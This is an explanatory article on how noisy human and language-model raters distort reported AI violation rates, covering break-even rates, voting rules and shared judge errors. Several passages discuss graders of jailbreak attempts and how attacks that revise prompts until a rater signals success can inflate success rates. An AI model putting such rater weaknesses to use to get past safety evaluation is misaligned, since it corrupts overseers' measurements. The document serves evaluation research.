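# Estimating AI violation rates from noisy rater labels

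## What does a reported violation rate measure?

Companies that build AI chatbots write policies that forbid certain behaviour, such as helping with fraud or giving instructions for making a weapon. A violation rate is the share of a system's responses that break such a policy. Developers publish violation rates when they release a model, and outside researchers use them to compare models. The over-refusal rate is the share of acceptable requests that the system turns away. Evaluators have to estimate both rates from labels. For the violation rate, a rater reads each response and labels it as a violation or not, and the evaluator counts the violation labels. The rater may be a crowd worker, a policy expert or another language model, which researchers call a judge. Raters of every kind make mistakes, so the number of responses labelled as violations can differ from the number of actual violations.

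### From a policy to a percentage

In September 2026, Anthropic published the system card for Claude Fable 5.1, a long safety document that accompanies the model's release. The card lists a "harmless response rate" of 94.67%, plus or minus 0.73 points, which amounts to a violation rate of 5.33%.

Anthropic tested the model on prompts covering 16 areas of its Usage Policy in seven languages. Every prompt was a request that was harmful or clearly broke the policy. The company graded whether each response facilitated the harm that the prompt asked for. The reported percentage is the share of prompts where the response did not facilitate that harm.

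Choices at each of these steps change the result. Anthropic measured the 5.33% violation rate without a system prompt, the instructions that a product puts before the user's message. With the system prompt from its own website, claude.ai, the rate fell to 0.47%.

A reported violation rate also depends on the wording of the prompts. *Single Canonical Prompts Underestimate LLM Safety's Surface-Form Sensitivity* (Zhou, Yao and colleagues, 2026) tested five models on 370 harmful requests, each written in five forms. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro gave unsafe help in response to 14.9% of the requests in their original English and 7.8% of the same requests in Chinese. The choice of rater also affects the rate. A simple program that searched for fixed strings of text labelled fewer than 1% of the study's responses as unsafe, while a language-model judge labelled between 8% and 13% as unsafe on average,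 depending on the form of the request.

Finally, an aggregation rule turns many labels into one figure. If several raters label the same response, the evaluator has to decide whether one flag is enough or a majority must agree. The evaluator also has to decide whether to count single responses or whole conversations. In its tests of longer conversations, Anthropic counts a conversation as appropriate only if the model behaved appropriately throughout. On suicide and self-harm, Fable 5.1 scored 99.30% on single messages and 60% on conversations. The two tests also differ in their prompts and grading, so the counting rule alone does not explain the gap, but a reader who saw only one of the figures would form a very different picture of the model from a reader who saw only the other.

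### Scoring the rater

The true rate, also called prevalence, is the share of responses that violate the policy. The reported rate is the share that raters labelled as violations. To find out how far apart they are, an evaluator needs reference labels, which are more careful labels, usually made by experts. The evaluator treats these as the truth, although experts also make mistakes. Responses with both a rater's label and a reference label make up a calibration set.

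Collot, Fraser and colleagues (2025) report a case from work at Meta in *Balanced Accuracy*. They checked a judge against reference labels on 1,000 responses, 83 of which were safety violations.

| | Reference label: violation | Reference label: no violation | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge flagged the response | 63 | 133 | 196 |
| Judge passed the response | 20 | 784 | 804 |
| Total | 83 | 917 | 1,000 |

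The true rate here is 8.3% and the reported rate is 19.6%. Four further quantities describe the judge.

- Sensitivity is the chance that the judge flags a response that is a violation. Here it is 63 out of 83, or 76%. The remaining 24% is the false-negative rate.
- Specificity is the chance that the judge passes a response that is not a violation: 784 out of 917, or 85.5%. The remaining 14.5% is the false-positive rate.
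- Precision is the share of flagged responses that are violations: 63 out of 196, or 32%.
- Youden's J is sensitivity plus specificity minus one, which comes to 0.61. A perfect rater has a J of 1. A rater that flags violations and acceptable responses equally often, as a coin would, has a J of 0.

Precision, unlike sensitivity and specificity, changes with the true violation rate. Suppose the same judge, with the same sensitivity and specificity, labelled 1,000 responses of which only 10 were violations. It would catch about 8 of the 10 and wrongly flag about 144 of the other 990, so its precision would drop to 5%. If 500 of the 1,000 were violations, its precision would be 84%. A reported precision of 84% therefore means little without the test set's true violation rate.

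Plain accuracy, the share of labels that match the reference labels, can mislead in a similar way. The judge in the table is 85% accurate. A second judge that Collot and colleagues tested on the same set was 90% accurate, although it caught only 47 of the 83 violations. A judge that passed every response would be 91.7% accurate, higher than either. Collot and colleagues prefer the judge in the table because it has a higher J (0.61 against 0.49). A judge multiplies the true difference between two models by J, so a higher J preserves more of that difference. Their preference makes sense for comparing models, but the second judge's raw violation rate of 11.6% was much closer to the true 8.3%.

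All of these definitions depend on which label counts as "positive", which here is the violation. Some papers, such as *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2026), treat "correct" as the positive label instead. With two labels, that choice swaps sensitivity and specificity and leaves J unchanged, but precision becomes the share of passed responses that are truly acceptable.

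### Three sources of error

Sampling error arises because another sample of 1,000 responses from the same model would give a slightly different percentage. For a reported rate p on n independent responses, the usual 95% margin is 1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n). At a rate of 19.6%, the margin is 2.5 percentage points either way with 1,000 responses and 0.25 points with 100,000. When violations are rare, a small sample may contain none. Sheahan and Carroll (2026), in *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, worked with about 100,000 conversations and note that a failure has to occur at a rate of roughly 0.003%, or three times in 100,000, for a 95% chance of seeing it at least once.

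Rater error does not shrink this way. If the judge in the table labelled 100,000 similar responses, its reported rate would settle between about 19.4% and 19.8%, while the true rate would still be 8.3%. The extra labels would only narrow the interval around the wrong number. Lee and colleagues give the example of a judge that approves everything, whose average score is perfect whatever the quality of the responses. Its reported violation rate would be zero for ten responses or ten million. The size and direction of the gap between the reported and true rates depend on the rater's two error rates and on the true rate. A margin such as Anthropic's 0.73 points normally covers only sampling error, so a narrow margin is not evidence that the grading was right.

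A violation rate also depends on how an ambiguous rule is interpreted. Fable 5.1's harmless response rate was almost two percentage points below that of Claude Opus 5, Anthropic's previous release, and Anthropic traced most of the gap to prompts about illegal drugs. In one case the model declined to name an injection dose but then described in detail how to make an injection safer. Anthropic writes that many of the flagged responses actively discouraged drug use, and that it deliberately grades conservatively to see more kinds of failure. A nurse at a needle exchange might judge the same response acceptable. Both interpretations are defensible, and hiring more raters would not settle which one Anthropic intended.

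Chew, Eckman and colleagues (2026), in *From Ground Truth to Measurement*, offer a way to think about the difference between a mistake and a second valid reading. They borrow from survey research and psychology, where researchers have long treated an answer as a true value plus error, and write an observed label as

observed label = true label + item difficulty + rater tendency + momentary slip.

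Item difficulty comes from the text itself. Chew and colleagues give the example "There is a bird in a cage that can talk", where even a careful reader may be unsure whether the bird or the cage can talk. A rater's tendency is a lasting trait, such as a lack of medical knowledge or a strong prior view, while a slip comes from tiredness or distraction. The equation assumes that each item has one true label. Chew and colleagues also give a second version for subjective tasks such as hate speech, in which the true label may differ from rater to rater. Under that version, some disagreement is legitimate, and "the true violation rate" has no single value until someone decides whose interpretation counts.

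When a policy is ambiguous, its owner usually writes a more detailed rule. That makes the true rate well defined again, but it also changes what the rate measures. For example, Anthropic's new test of influence operations grades partial help toward a harmful outcome as harmful even if the model doesn't complete the request. A model could score worse under the new criteria without any change in its behaviour. Rules also differ between companies. When Sheahan and Carroll compared 15 models from four developers, they didn't use the internal categories of OpenAI, their employer, because laboratories draw different lines around permissible content. Instead, they asked a judge model to report anything it considered misaligned. This avoids holding one company to another's rules, but it leaves the standard to the judge.

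### Why agreement between raters is not accuracy

Reference labels are expensive, so evaluators often check a rater by comparing it with another rater. In their study of prompt wording, Zhou and colleagues used Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6 as the judge and had OpenAI's GPT-4o judge 250 of the same responses. The two judges agreed on whether a response was unsafe 95.2% of the time. One flagged 21 responses and the other 19, so their unsafe rates were nearly identical, at 8.4% and 7.6%. Cohen's kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance on a scale where 0 is chance level and 1 is perfect agreement, was 0.67.

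Kappa is much lower than 95.2% because most of the responses were safe, and two raters who seldom flag anything will agree on most responses whatever they flag. If each judge had flagged the same number of responses at random, they would still have agreed about 85% of the time. The published figures imply that the judges flagged 14 responses in common and disagreed on 12, with 7 flagged only by one judge and 5 only by the other. They therefore agreed on barely more than half of the 26 responses that at least one judge considered unsafe. Their violation rates match because the disagreements nearly cancel.

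Zhou and colleagues take the similar rates as a sign that their headline figures do not depend on one judge's calibration. That is a fair reading for these two judges, but it does not establish the true rate. If only the 14 shared flags are real violations, the true rate in the sample is 5.6%. If all 26 items flagged by either judge are real violations, it is 10.4%. If both judges also missed ten others, it is 14.4%. All three cases are consistent with 95.2% agreement and a kappa of 0.67. The last is a practical concern because language models may share blind spots, which Zhou and colleagues list as a limitation.

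Consistency over time has the same weakness. Two of the five models were given the original prompts five times, and no request that had received a safe label received an unsafe one on a repeat, although the wording of the responses often changed. A judge that misreads a certain kind of response in the same way every time would produce equally stable labels.

Their comparison with a person is better evidence. A human annotator labelled 185 responses without seeing the judge's labels, and the kappa between the two was 0.86 for unsafe responses. This is closer to a test of accuracy if one accepts the annotator's labels as reference labels, though there was only one annotator. The 0.86 is also not directly comparable with the 0.67, because the human-labelled sample deliberately included extra unsafe responses. Collot and colleagues point out that kappa can fall toward zero when one label is rare,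 even for a rater that detects the rare label well. They argue that correcting for chance agreement serves no purpose when an evaluator already has reference labels, and that sensitivity and specificity measure the rater's accuracy directly.

### Hard prompts and ordinary use

Even with a perfect rater, a violation rate depends on which requests are counted. Anthropic's 5.33% for Fable 5.1 is a share of harmful requests, not of all conversations. Developers often choose test prompts because earlier models failed on them. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the company built its main safety tests around cases in which its existing models were not yet giving ideal responses, and the resulting error rates are "not representative of average production traffic". OpenAI adds that policies, graders and datasets change over time, so scores from older system cards are generally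 not comparable with the new ones.

A violation rate can depend heavily on which messages are counted. According to OpenAI figures reported by Gizmodo, about 0.01% of messages to ChatGPT contain possible signs of a mental health emergency related to psychosis or mania. If a model mishandled 5% of these messages, its violation rate would be 5% on a test set made up only of such messages, but 0.0005% across all messages. OpenAI claimed 18 billion messages a week, so that would be 90,000 failures a week. The 5% rate is useful for comparing two models on difficult cases, and the weekly count for judging how much harm is likely.

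OpenAI replays real conversations to estimate rates in ordinary use before a release. *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (OpenAI, 2026) describes how researchers remove the old model's last response from a recent conversation, let the new model write a replacement, and grade the result. They analysed about 1.3 million conversations. For behaviours whose frequency changed by a factor of 1.5 or more after release, the replays predicted the direction of the change and the new rate better than tests on hard prompts did. Hard prompts are still needed for the rarest failures, because a million replayed conversations will probably not contain something that happens once in ten million.

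Rater error also matters more in ordinary use than on hard prompts, because violations are much rarer. If the true violation rate in ordinary traffic were 0.01%, the judge in the table would still flag 14.5% of the acceptable responses. Its reported rate would be about 14.5%, and only about one flag in 1,900 would be a real violation.

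## How far, and in which direction, do rater errors move the rate?

The judge in the previous section would report a violation rate of about 14.5% in traffic where the true rate was 0.01%. That figure comes from a short formula that combines the true rate, the rater's sensitivity and the rater's false-positive rate. The same formula shows when a reported rate will be too high or too low, and by how much.

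### The formula

A rater's flags fall on two groups of responses. Some flags land on real violations, and these make up a share of all responses equal to the true rate times the sensitivity. The others land on acceptable responses, and their share is one minus the true rate, times the false-positive rate. Adding the two gives

reported rate = true rate × sensitivity + (1 − true rate) × false-positive rate.

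Suppose a rater has a sensitivity of 0.85 and a specificity of 0.95, so it misses 15% of violations and wrongly flags 5% of acceptable responses. These numbers are invented but realistic, and later sections use the same rater. The table shows its expected results for 1,000 responses.

| Violations among 1,000 responses | Violations flagged | Acceptable responses flagged | Reported rate |
|---|---|---|---|
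| 10 (true rate 1%) | 8.5 | 49.5 | 5.8% |
| 100 (true rate 10%) | 85 | 45 | 13% |
| 500 (true rate 50%) | 425 | 25 | 45% |

At a true rate of 1% the rater reports nearly six times too many violations, and at 50% it reports too few. Collecting the terms that contain the true rate makes the pattern easier to see:

reported rate = false-positive rate + J × true rate.

The reported rate rises linearly with the true rate. Its intercept is the false-positive rate and its slope is J, which for the constructed rater is 0.85 + 0.95 − 1 = 0.80. A model that never broke the policy would still have a reported rate of 5%, and a model that always broke it would have a reported rate of 85%.

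### The break-even rate

The line crosses the true rate at one point, where the violations that the rater misses are exactly as numerous as the acceptable responses that it wrongly flags:

break-even rate = false-positive rate / (false-positive rate + false-negative rate).

The constructed rater's errors cancel when the true violation rate is 0.05 / (0.05 + 0.15), or 25%. Among 1,000 responses with 250 violations, it would miss 37.5 violations and wrongly flag 37.5 acceptable responses, so the reported rate would be right even though 75 labels were wrong. When the true rate is below 25%, there are so many acceptable responses that false flags outnumber misses and the rater overstates the rate, while above 25% it understates the rate.

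Lee and colleagues give an example of a judge with larger errors. When their figures are converted so that violations are the positive label, the judge misses 30% of violations and wrongly flags 10% of acceptable responses. Its break-even rate is also 25%, because the break-even depends only on the ratio of the two error rates, which is three to one for both raters. With that ratio fixed, the gap between the reported and true rates grows with the sum of the two error rates. At a true rate of 10%, the constructed rater reports 13% and Lee and colleagues' judge reports 16%, twice as far from the true rate.

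Break-even rates can be much lower than 25%. Collot and colleagues describe a second case from Meta, a check of response formats, in which 200 of 1,000 responses belonged to the class that two judges had to detect. One judge flagged 70 responses and the other 40, so they reported rates of 7% and 4% when the true rate was 20%. Both missed at least three quarters of the cases. The first judge made few false flags and has a break-even rate of about 3%, while the second made none and so can never overstate a rate.

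Released models usually have low violation rates, and at low rates a rater's false-positive rate affects the reported rate far more than its sensitivity does. At a true rate of 1%, raising the constructed rater's sensitivity from 0.85 to 1 would move its reported rate from 5.8% to 5.95%, slightly further from the truth. Raising its specificity from 0.95 to 0.99, which cuts the false-positive rate from 5% to 1%, would lower the reported rate to 1.8%.

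### Why progress looks smaller than it is

Suppose a developer retrains a model and halves its true violation rate from 2% to 1%. The rate measured by the constructed rater would fall from 6.6% to 5.8%, a relative drop of only about an eighth. The false-positive rate adds the same 5 points to both figures, so it cancels in the difference, but the difference still shrinks from 1 point to 0.8 because the slope of the line is 0.80.

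*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) also shows that the reported difference between two models is J times the true difference if the judge errs at the same rates on both. When two language-model judges graded answers to mathematics and biology questions, Fiedler measured J between 0.09 and 0.67, depending on the judge, the subject and the model that answered. At a J of 0.09, a true improvement of 10 points would appear as about 0.9 points.

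Rater errors also make a change harder to distinguish from chance. An evaluator with a perfect rater would need about 2,300 responses from each version of the model to have an 80% chance of detecting the fall from 2% to 1% at the usual 5% significance level. With the constructed rater, the evaluator would need about 14,000 from each, because the measured difference is smaller and the false flags add noise.

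The judge with the higher J, which Collot and colleagues advise choosing, does not always need fewer responses to detect a change. Of the two Meta judges from the previous section, the first has the higher J. By the same calculation, detecting a fall in the violation rate from 20% to 10% takes about 750 responses per version with the first judge and 820 with the second. Detecting a fall from 2% to 1% takes about 54,000 with the first and 49,000 with the second, because the second judge has a lower false-positive rate, which outweighs its lower J when violations are rare.

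### How large the errors are in practice

Much of the evidence on automated raters comes from research on jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get past a model's safety training. Mu (2026), in *An Empirical Measurement of Jailbreaking Evaluators*, ran six widely used automated raters on the same human-labelled responses. HarmBench is a classifier trained for the purpose, and the other five prompt a general language model. JailbreakBench asks for a single overall verdict, while JADES splits the harmful request into weighted sub-questions and scores the answer to each. StrongReject first checks for a refusal and then rates how specific and convincing the answer is. Mu ran all five on the same underlying model so that differences between them would reflect the method, and used an uncensored version of Qwen so that refusals to grade harmful text would not count as errors.

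The first dataset, JailbreakQR, has 400 responses from four models under five kinds of attack. The second, JailMeter-Eva, has 330 responses from GPT-4o mini under eight kinds of attack, and is harder to grade because it contains no outright refusals. Human annotators marked 73 of the 330 as successful jailbreaks, the positive label here.

JADES made the fewest errors on both sets, with false-positive rates of 5.8% on JailbreakQR and 3.9% on JailMeter-Eva. On JailMeter-Eva, the published scores imply that it caught 67 of the 73 successful jailbreaks, a sensitivity of 92%. StrongReject caught 65 and JailbreakBench 55. The table gives the formula's results for these three raters, using their error rates on JailMeter-Eva, and for the two Meta judges.

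| Rater | Sensitivity | False-positive rate | J | Break-even rate | Reported when the true rate is 1% | Reported when the true rate is 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constructed rater | 85% | 5% | 0.80 | 25% | 5.8% | 45% |
| JADES | 92% | 3.9% | 0.88 | 32% | 4.8% | 48% |
| StrongReject | 89% | 5.8% | 0.83 | 35% | 6.7% | 47% |
| JailbreakBench | 75% | 11.7% | 0.64 | 32% | 12.3% | 44% |
| First Meta judge | 76% | 14.5% | 0.61 | 38% | 15.1% | 45% |
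| Second Meta judge | 57% | 7.5% | 0.49 | 15% | 8.0% | 32% |

None of these raters could accurately measure a true rate of 1% without correction. Even with JADES, the reported rate would be almost five times the true rate. The false-positive rate of JADES is also uncertain, because it is estimated from 10 wrong flags among 257 failed jailbreaks. Its 95% interval runs from about 2% to 7%, so at a true rate of 1% the reported rate could be between 3% and 8%.

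The reported rates look much better on the dataset itself, JailMeter-Eva, where the true success rate is 22%. JADES gives 23%, and JailbreakBench gives 26% despite mislabelling 48 of the 330 responses. Most of the errors cancel because the true rate happens to be fairly near the break-even rates of both raters. On JailbreakQR, where roughly 53% of the responses are successful jailbreaks, JADES gives about 50%. JADES therefore overstates the rate on one dataset and understates it on the other, as the formula predicts when the true rates are on either side of its break-even rate.

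The number of errors also depends on the underlying model. Chu, Li and colleagues (2025), who designed the method and built JailbreakQR, reported in *JADES* that the method agreed with the human labels on 98.5% of those 400 responses, or about 6 errors. Mu used a different underlying model and measured 92.3% agreement, or about 31 errors.

Chu and colleagues also used JADES to regrade five published attacks. One had a reported success rate above 93% against GPT-3.5 Turbo, and regrading lowered it to 69%. If the JADES grades were correct and both figures described the same responses, the earlier method counted at least 77% of the failed attempts as successes. That is far worse than any rater in the table, so ordinary slips are unlikely to explain it. Part of the gap comes from a stricter definition, since Chu and colleagues treat an answer as a failure if it is too vague to help the attacker.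 The attacks themselves may account for some of the rest. Many of them revise a prompt until a success signal appears, so they will sometimes stop at a response that the rater has misjudged.

Trade-offs between the two kinds of error also appear outside English. In *Who Judges the Judges?*, Yang, Huang and colleagues (2026) tested seven automated safety judges on Chinese questions and answers. On questions rewritten to disguise harmful intent, no judge had both the highest sensitivity and the lowest false-positive rate. All seven missed more violations when the rewriting used an acrostic, which hides a message in the first characters of successive lines. According to the reference labels, the four models under test gave unsafe answers to between 0.93% and 3.35% of the plain questions and between 11.68% and 30.05% of the disguised ones. The constructed rater would report 0.93% as 5.7% and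 30.05% as 29.0%, so a single results table could overstate some rates and understate others.

False-positive rates can be far lower on everyday conversations than on jailbreaks. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026) estimates that automatic labelling would mark about 0.056% of the model's conversation turns in ordinary use as potentially violating the company's harassment policy. For any rater better than chance, the false-positive rate cannot exceed the reported rate. The two are equal when there are no violations, and the reported rate rises as violations become more common. The labelling system must therefore have wrongly flagged fewer than about 6 in every 10,000 acceptable turns. The reported rate does not show how many violations the system missed.

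### A low score that came from translations

The same system card documents grading errors large enough to reverse a comparison between models. OpenAI tests its models on deliberately difficult conversations and reports the share of responses that its policies allow. In the hate category, GPT-5.5 scored 0.868 and its predecessor, GPT-5.4 Thinking, scored 0.943, so the reported violation rate more than doubled, from 5.7% to 13.2%.

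In a footnote to the 0.868, OpenAI writes that the score "was caused by requests to translate text containing disallowed content" and that these "do not in fact violate our policies", which means the grader had flagged acceptable responses. According to the formula, if GPT-5.5's true rate had been the same 5.7% and the grader had missed no violations, a false-positive rate of about 8% would have produced the whole increase. Two raters in the table above, JailbreakBench and the first Meta judge, have higher false-positive rates than that.

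The footnote does not explain why GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 scored higher on the same test. One possibility is that GPT-5.5 translated text that those two models had declined to translate, so the grader had a larger number of acceptable responses that it could wrongly flag. In that case the grader's false-positive rate differed between the models, and subtracting one model's score from another's would not cancel the error.

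OpenAI found the problem because it investigated a score that looked bad. A grader that missed violations would have raised the score, and a developer has less reason to investigate a good result. If developers mostly check their graders after disappointing scores, the errors that remain in published figures will tend to understate violation rates.

Eleven weeks later, OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) gave GPT-5.5 a hate score of 1.000, so its reported violation rate in that category fell from 13.2% to zero. OpenAI had merged its harassment test into the hate test, but it gives no specific reason for the new figure. The scores of GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 in that row are identical to those in the earlier card, although all three had scored lower on harassment than on hate. It is therefore unclear whether every figure in the row comes from the same test and grader, and the older models'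 scores may still include translations flagged by mistake.

Whether those flags were mistakes depends on the policy. Yang and colleagues use the opposite rule in their benchmark. They count a faithful translation of text that breaks the policy as unsafe, because it reproduces the harmful meaning for the user, unless the translation is clearly framed by criticism, moderation or a similar purpose. Under that rule, the grader would have been right to flag many of the responses behind GPT-5.5's 0.868.

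## Does a majority vote of several raters fix the problem?

Evaluators often ask several raters to label each response and keep the label that most of them chose. The other raters can outvote one who makes a mistake, so a panel of mediocre raters may produce better labels than any of its members. The size of the improvement depends on whether the raters make their mistakes on the same responses.

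### Three raters with independent errors

Suppose three raters label every response, and each has the constructed rater's sensitivity of 0.85 and false-positive rate of 5%. Suppose also that, among responses with the same true label, knowing that one rater made a mistake doesn't change the probability that another did. Statisticians call this conditional independence.

The majority flags a violation when two or three raters flag it. All three do so with probability 0.85³. Exactly two do so with probability 3 × 0.85² × 0.15, because any one of the three can be the rater that misses it. Therefore

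majority's sensitivity = 3 × 0.85² × 0.15 + 0.85³ = 0.94.

The same sum for acceptable responses gives

majority's false-positive rate = 3 × 0.05² × 0.95 + 0.05³ = 0.7%.

At a true violation rate of 1%, the majority vote gives an estimate of about 1.7%, compared with 5.8% from a single rater. A majority vote of five such raters would give 1.1%.

A majority vote reduces the error rate proportionally more when the raters are already accurate. *Are LLM Safety Judges Policy-Invariant?* (2026) gives an upper bound for three independent judges: the majority's error rate is at most three times the square of the average individual error rate. If the average is 5%, the bound is 0.75%. If it is 35%, the bound is 37%, which doesn't guarantee an improvement, though the exact formula for three judges with equal error rates gives 28%.

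A majority vote does worse than a single rater on any kind of response that each rater gets wrong more than half the time. In the format check at Meta, one judge caught only 40 of 200 cases. A majority of three independent judges like it would catch about 21.

Another weakness of a majority vote is that it treats all raters as equally good, as Raykar, Yu and colleagues (2010) point out in *Learning From Crowds*. If an expert with a false-positive rate of 0.5% votes with two novices whose rates are 10%, the majority's rate is 1.1%, more than double the expert's. An evaluator can weight raters by their reliability, but only after estimating their error rates.

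### The voting rule changes the rate

A majority vote is one way to combine three labels. An evaluator who worries about missing violations may count a response if any rater flags it. An evaluator who worries about false accusations may require all three to flag it. The table shows the results of each rule for the same three independent raters.

| Rule | Sensitivity | False-positive rate | Reported when the true rate is 1% | Reported when it is 10% | Reported when it is 50% |
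|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One rater | 85% | 5% | 5.8% | 13% | 45% |
| Any rater flags | 99.7% | 14% | 15.1% | 22.8% | 57% |
| Majority flags | 94% | 0.7% | 1.7% | 10.0% | 47% |
| All three must flag | 61% | 0.01% | 0.6% | 6.2% | 31% |

At a true rate of 1%, the same labels can give a reported rate of 0.6% or 15.1%, depending on the rule for combining them. Requiring all three raters to flag a violation gives the closest estimate when the true rate is 1%, while a majority vote gives the closest estimate at 10% and 50%. The best rule therefore depends on the true rate, which is what the evaluator is trying to measure.

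The voting rule can also change the apparent effect of a safety measure. Han and Takahashi (2026), in *Safety Direction Adapter*, tested a small weight update meant to restore refusals in models that had lost some of them through further training. Three language-model judges labelled each response as a refusal or a violation. By majority vote, the update improved the average safety score of eight variants of Llama 3.2 1B by 8.5 points. When Han and Takahashi recounted the votes so that a response was a violation only if all three judges called it one, the improvement grew to 26.6 points.

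They rejected the second rule because it inflated the result, and reported the smaller figure. That was the cautious choice, but without human labels they could not tell which figure was closer to the truth.

### Responses that mislead every rater

The arithmetic above treats every acceptable response as equally easy to judge, but some are harder than others. A chemistry safety lesson or a faithful translation of a hateful post may look like a violation to almost any rater, while a cake recipe will not.

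Suppose that 5% of harmless responses look like violations, and that each rater flags these with probability 0.8 and the other harmless responses with probability 0.0105. Each rater's overall false-positive rate is then 0.05 × 0.8 + 0.95 × 0.0105, which is still about 5%, so testing one rater alone would not distinguish it from the constructed one.

A majority of the three raters flags a misleading response with probability 3 × 0.8² × 0.2 + 0.8³, or about 0.90. These responses add 4.5 percentage points to the panel's false-positive rate, and the other harmless responses add only 0.03. When the true violation rate is 1%, the panel reports 5.4%, only slightly better than the 5.8% a single rater reports.

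Adding more raters of the same kind does not help. With nine raters, the majority flags 98% of the misleading responses and the reported rate returns to 5.8%. A majority vote reinforces the judgment most raters tend to make about a response, so it removes false flags only on responses that each rater would usually judge correctly. The majority also misses subtle violations if the raters overlook the same ones.

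Balasubramanian, Podkopaev and Kasiviswanathan (2026) prove in *Dependence-Aware Label Aggregation for LLM-as-a-Judge via Ising Models* that a method assuming independent errors can keep making mistakes however many judges vote, even if every judge is better than chance. In the cases they construct, the judges sometimes agree on the wrong label, and the method treats their agreement as strong evidence.

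### How often judges share mistakes

Hu and Qu (2026), in *Social Pressure Breaks Majority Voting in LLM Safety Panels*, tested majority voting on safety labels. Six open-weight models judged items from six datasets, and the panel flagged an item when at least four models did. The average model falsely flagged 36.4% of the benign items, and the panel falsely flagged 21.6%. If the models had erred independently, each at its own measured rate, the panel would have falsely flagged only 8.6%. The vote therefore removed about two fifths of the false flags instead of about three quarters. Hu and Qu attribute the shortfall to the models finding the same items difficult. The problem becomes far worse if the judges read the same misleading message before they vote, because it can push all of them toward the same wrong label.

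In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) tested nine models from seven families on deciding whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. Each item's reference label was the majority of 100 human labels. All nine models were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items, while independent errors would have produced fewer than one such item. When the nine agreed unanimously, they were wrong 9.1% of the time, compared with about 0.02% if their errors had been independent. The panel's accuracy was 72.0%, and the best single model's was 71.8%.

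The sample deliberately included many items that people disagree on, so some of these "errors" may be defensible readings. However, Kohli found much the same dependence among the 179 items where at least 80% of the human labels matched.

Researchers often summarise shared mistakes with an effective number of judges:

effective number = n / (1 + (n − 1) × average error correlation).

Here n is the number of judges. The error correlation is 0 if two judges' mistakes are unrelated and 1 if they always err together. Kohli's nine models had an average correlation of 0.39, so their votes contained about as much information as those of 2.2 independent judges. At that correlation, even an unlimited number of judges would be equivalent to only 2.6 independent ones. These figures do not predict the accuracy of a majority vote.

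More accurate judges do not necessarily make more independent errors. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, asked GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 to pick the better of two responses. Each was 91–93% accurate on a general benchmark, but their errors had a correlation of 0.56, and they made the same error 7.7 times as often as independent judges would. On a safety dataset the correlation was 0.60, and the majority vote was right on 68% of the pairs, slightly below the average judge's 71%. The raters in the example of misleading responses have a similar correlation, about 0.62 on harmless responses, so the example is not extreme.

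Because raters share mistakes, an evaluator who treats ten votes on one response as ten independent observations will also understate the margin of error. When Hossain and colleagues drew repeated samples of 100 response pairs from one category, a test that counted every vote found a significant difference in 79% of the samples, while a test that counted each pair once did so in 52%.

### Why they share them

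Balasubramanian and colleagues list several likely causes: judges learn from overlapping training data, have similar architectures, often receive the same prompt and fail in similar ways. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, found support for part of this list in answers from more than 350 models. On one set of multiple-choice questions, two models that were both wrong chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with a third for random choice. The overlap was larger for models from the same company, with the same architecture or of similar size. It was also larger for more accurate models, even after accounting for those factors.

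Choosing judges from different companies has a small measured benefit. In Kohli's panel, the average correlation was about 0.44 for pairs from the same company and 0.39 for pairs from different ones, and the three most correlated pairs were all from different companies. Rewording the prompt made almost no difference, and asking the models to reason step by step made their errors more alike. Hossain and colleagues likewise found that the leading models from three companies were at least as correlated as three Gemini models from Google. They tested model family, prompt style and training seed, and none explained the shared errors.

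Combining strong and weak judges increased the effective number of judges more than it improved accuracy. Errors of leading models and small open models had a correlation of only 0.07, and adding five small models to six leading ones doubled the effective number of judges on the general benchmark, from 1.9 to 3.8. The mixed panel was right on 91.5% of the pairs, while GPT, Claude and Grok alone reached 93.3%.

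Human raters share mistakes as well. *The Benefits of a Model of Annotation* (Passonneau and Carpenter, 2014) describes a project to mark names in text in which annotators tended to miss the same hard-to-spot names. In Kohli's data, ten human labels were equivalent to between four and six independent ones, and the nine models' labels to roughly half as many. That comparison favours the humans somewhat, because the reference labels came from the same pool of annotators.

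### A panel that seldom agrees

Han and Takahashi's panel had the opposite problem, frequent disagreement. Its three judges, Qwen3.5-27B, Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 3 4B, labelled 275,966 responses and all agreed on only 22.4% of them. Qwen and Llama agreed on 53.5%, Llama and Gemma on 49.0%, and Qwen and Gemma on 36.2%. Each question had two permitted answers, such as "refusal" or "accept", so three judges answering by coin flip would all agree 25% of the time, and any two would agree half the time.

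When the three labels differ, at least one judge is wrong. These figures therefore imply that the three judges' error rates add up to at least 77.6%, an average of about 26% per judge, even if the majority was always right.

A majority label then usually means that two judges outvoted a third. If the judges are equally accurate, err independently, and recognise violations and acceptable responses equally well, such a label is exactly as reliable as one judge's label, because two opposing votes cancel out and leave the evidence of a single vote.

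The results depended heavily on the judge. On variants of Qwen3 1.7B, the update improved the safety score by 3.5 points by majority vote but lowered it by 22 points by Gemma's labels alone, though the Gemma figure leaves out one of the four variants. Han and Takahashi also had a separate AI agent relabel a sample. Its labels matched the majority vote on 79% of responses to a general set of harmful requests, but on only 52.5% of responses to cybersecurity requests, about what guessing would give.

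Han and Takahashi take the low agreement as a sign that the material is difficult. They consider two-to-one labels usable but advise treating the size of their improvements as only a rough indication. The cybersecurity results may not support even that, because two of the judges often contradict each other and there are no human labels to show which one is right.

Judges sometimes disagree because they apply different definitions. *Do Encoders Suffice?* (2026) combined seven safety judges, including trained classifiers and general models with different grading prompts. Their Fleiss' kappa, a version of kappa for more than two raters, was about 0.23. A majority vote of such judges estimates how often responses break most of seven different rules, which may differ from how often they break any particular policy.

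To get cleaner labels, the paper kept only responses that every judge called safe or at least five called harmful. This is reasonable for building a test set, but it would distort a violation rate because the discarded responses are the ones that are hard to judge. If an evaluator kept only the unanimous labels of three independent constructed raters, a true rate of 1% would appear as 0.7%.

### When a majority is enough

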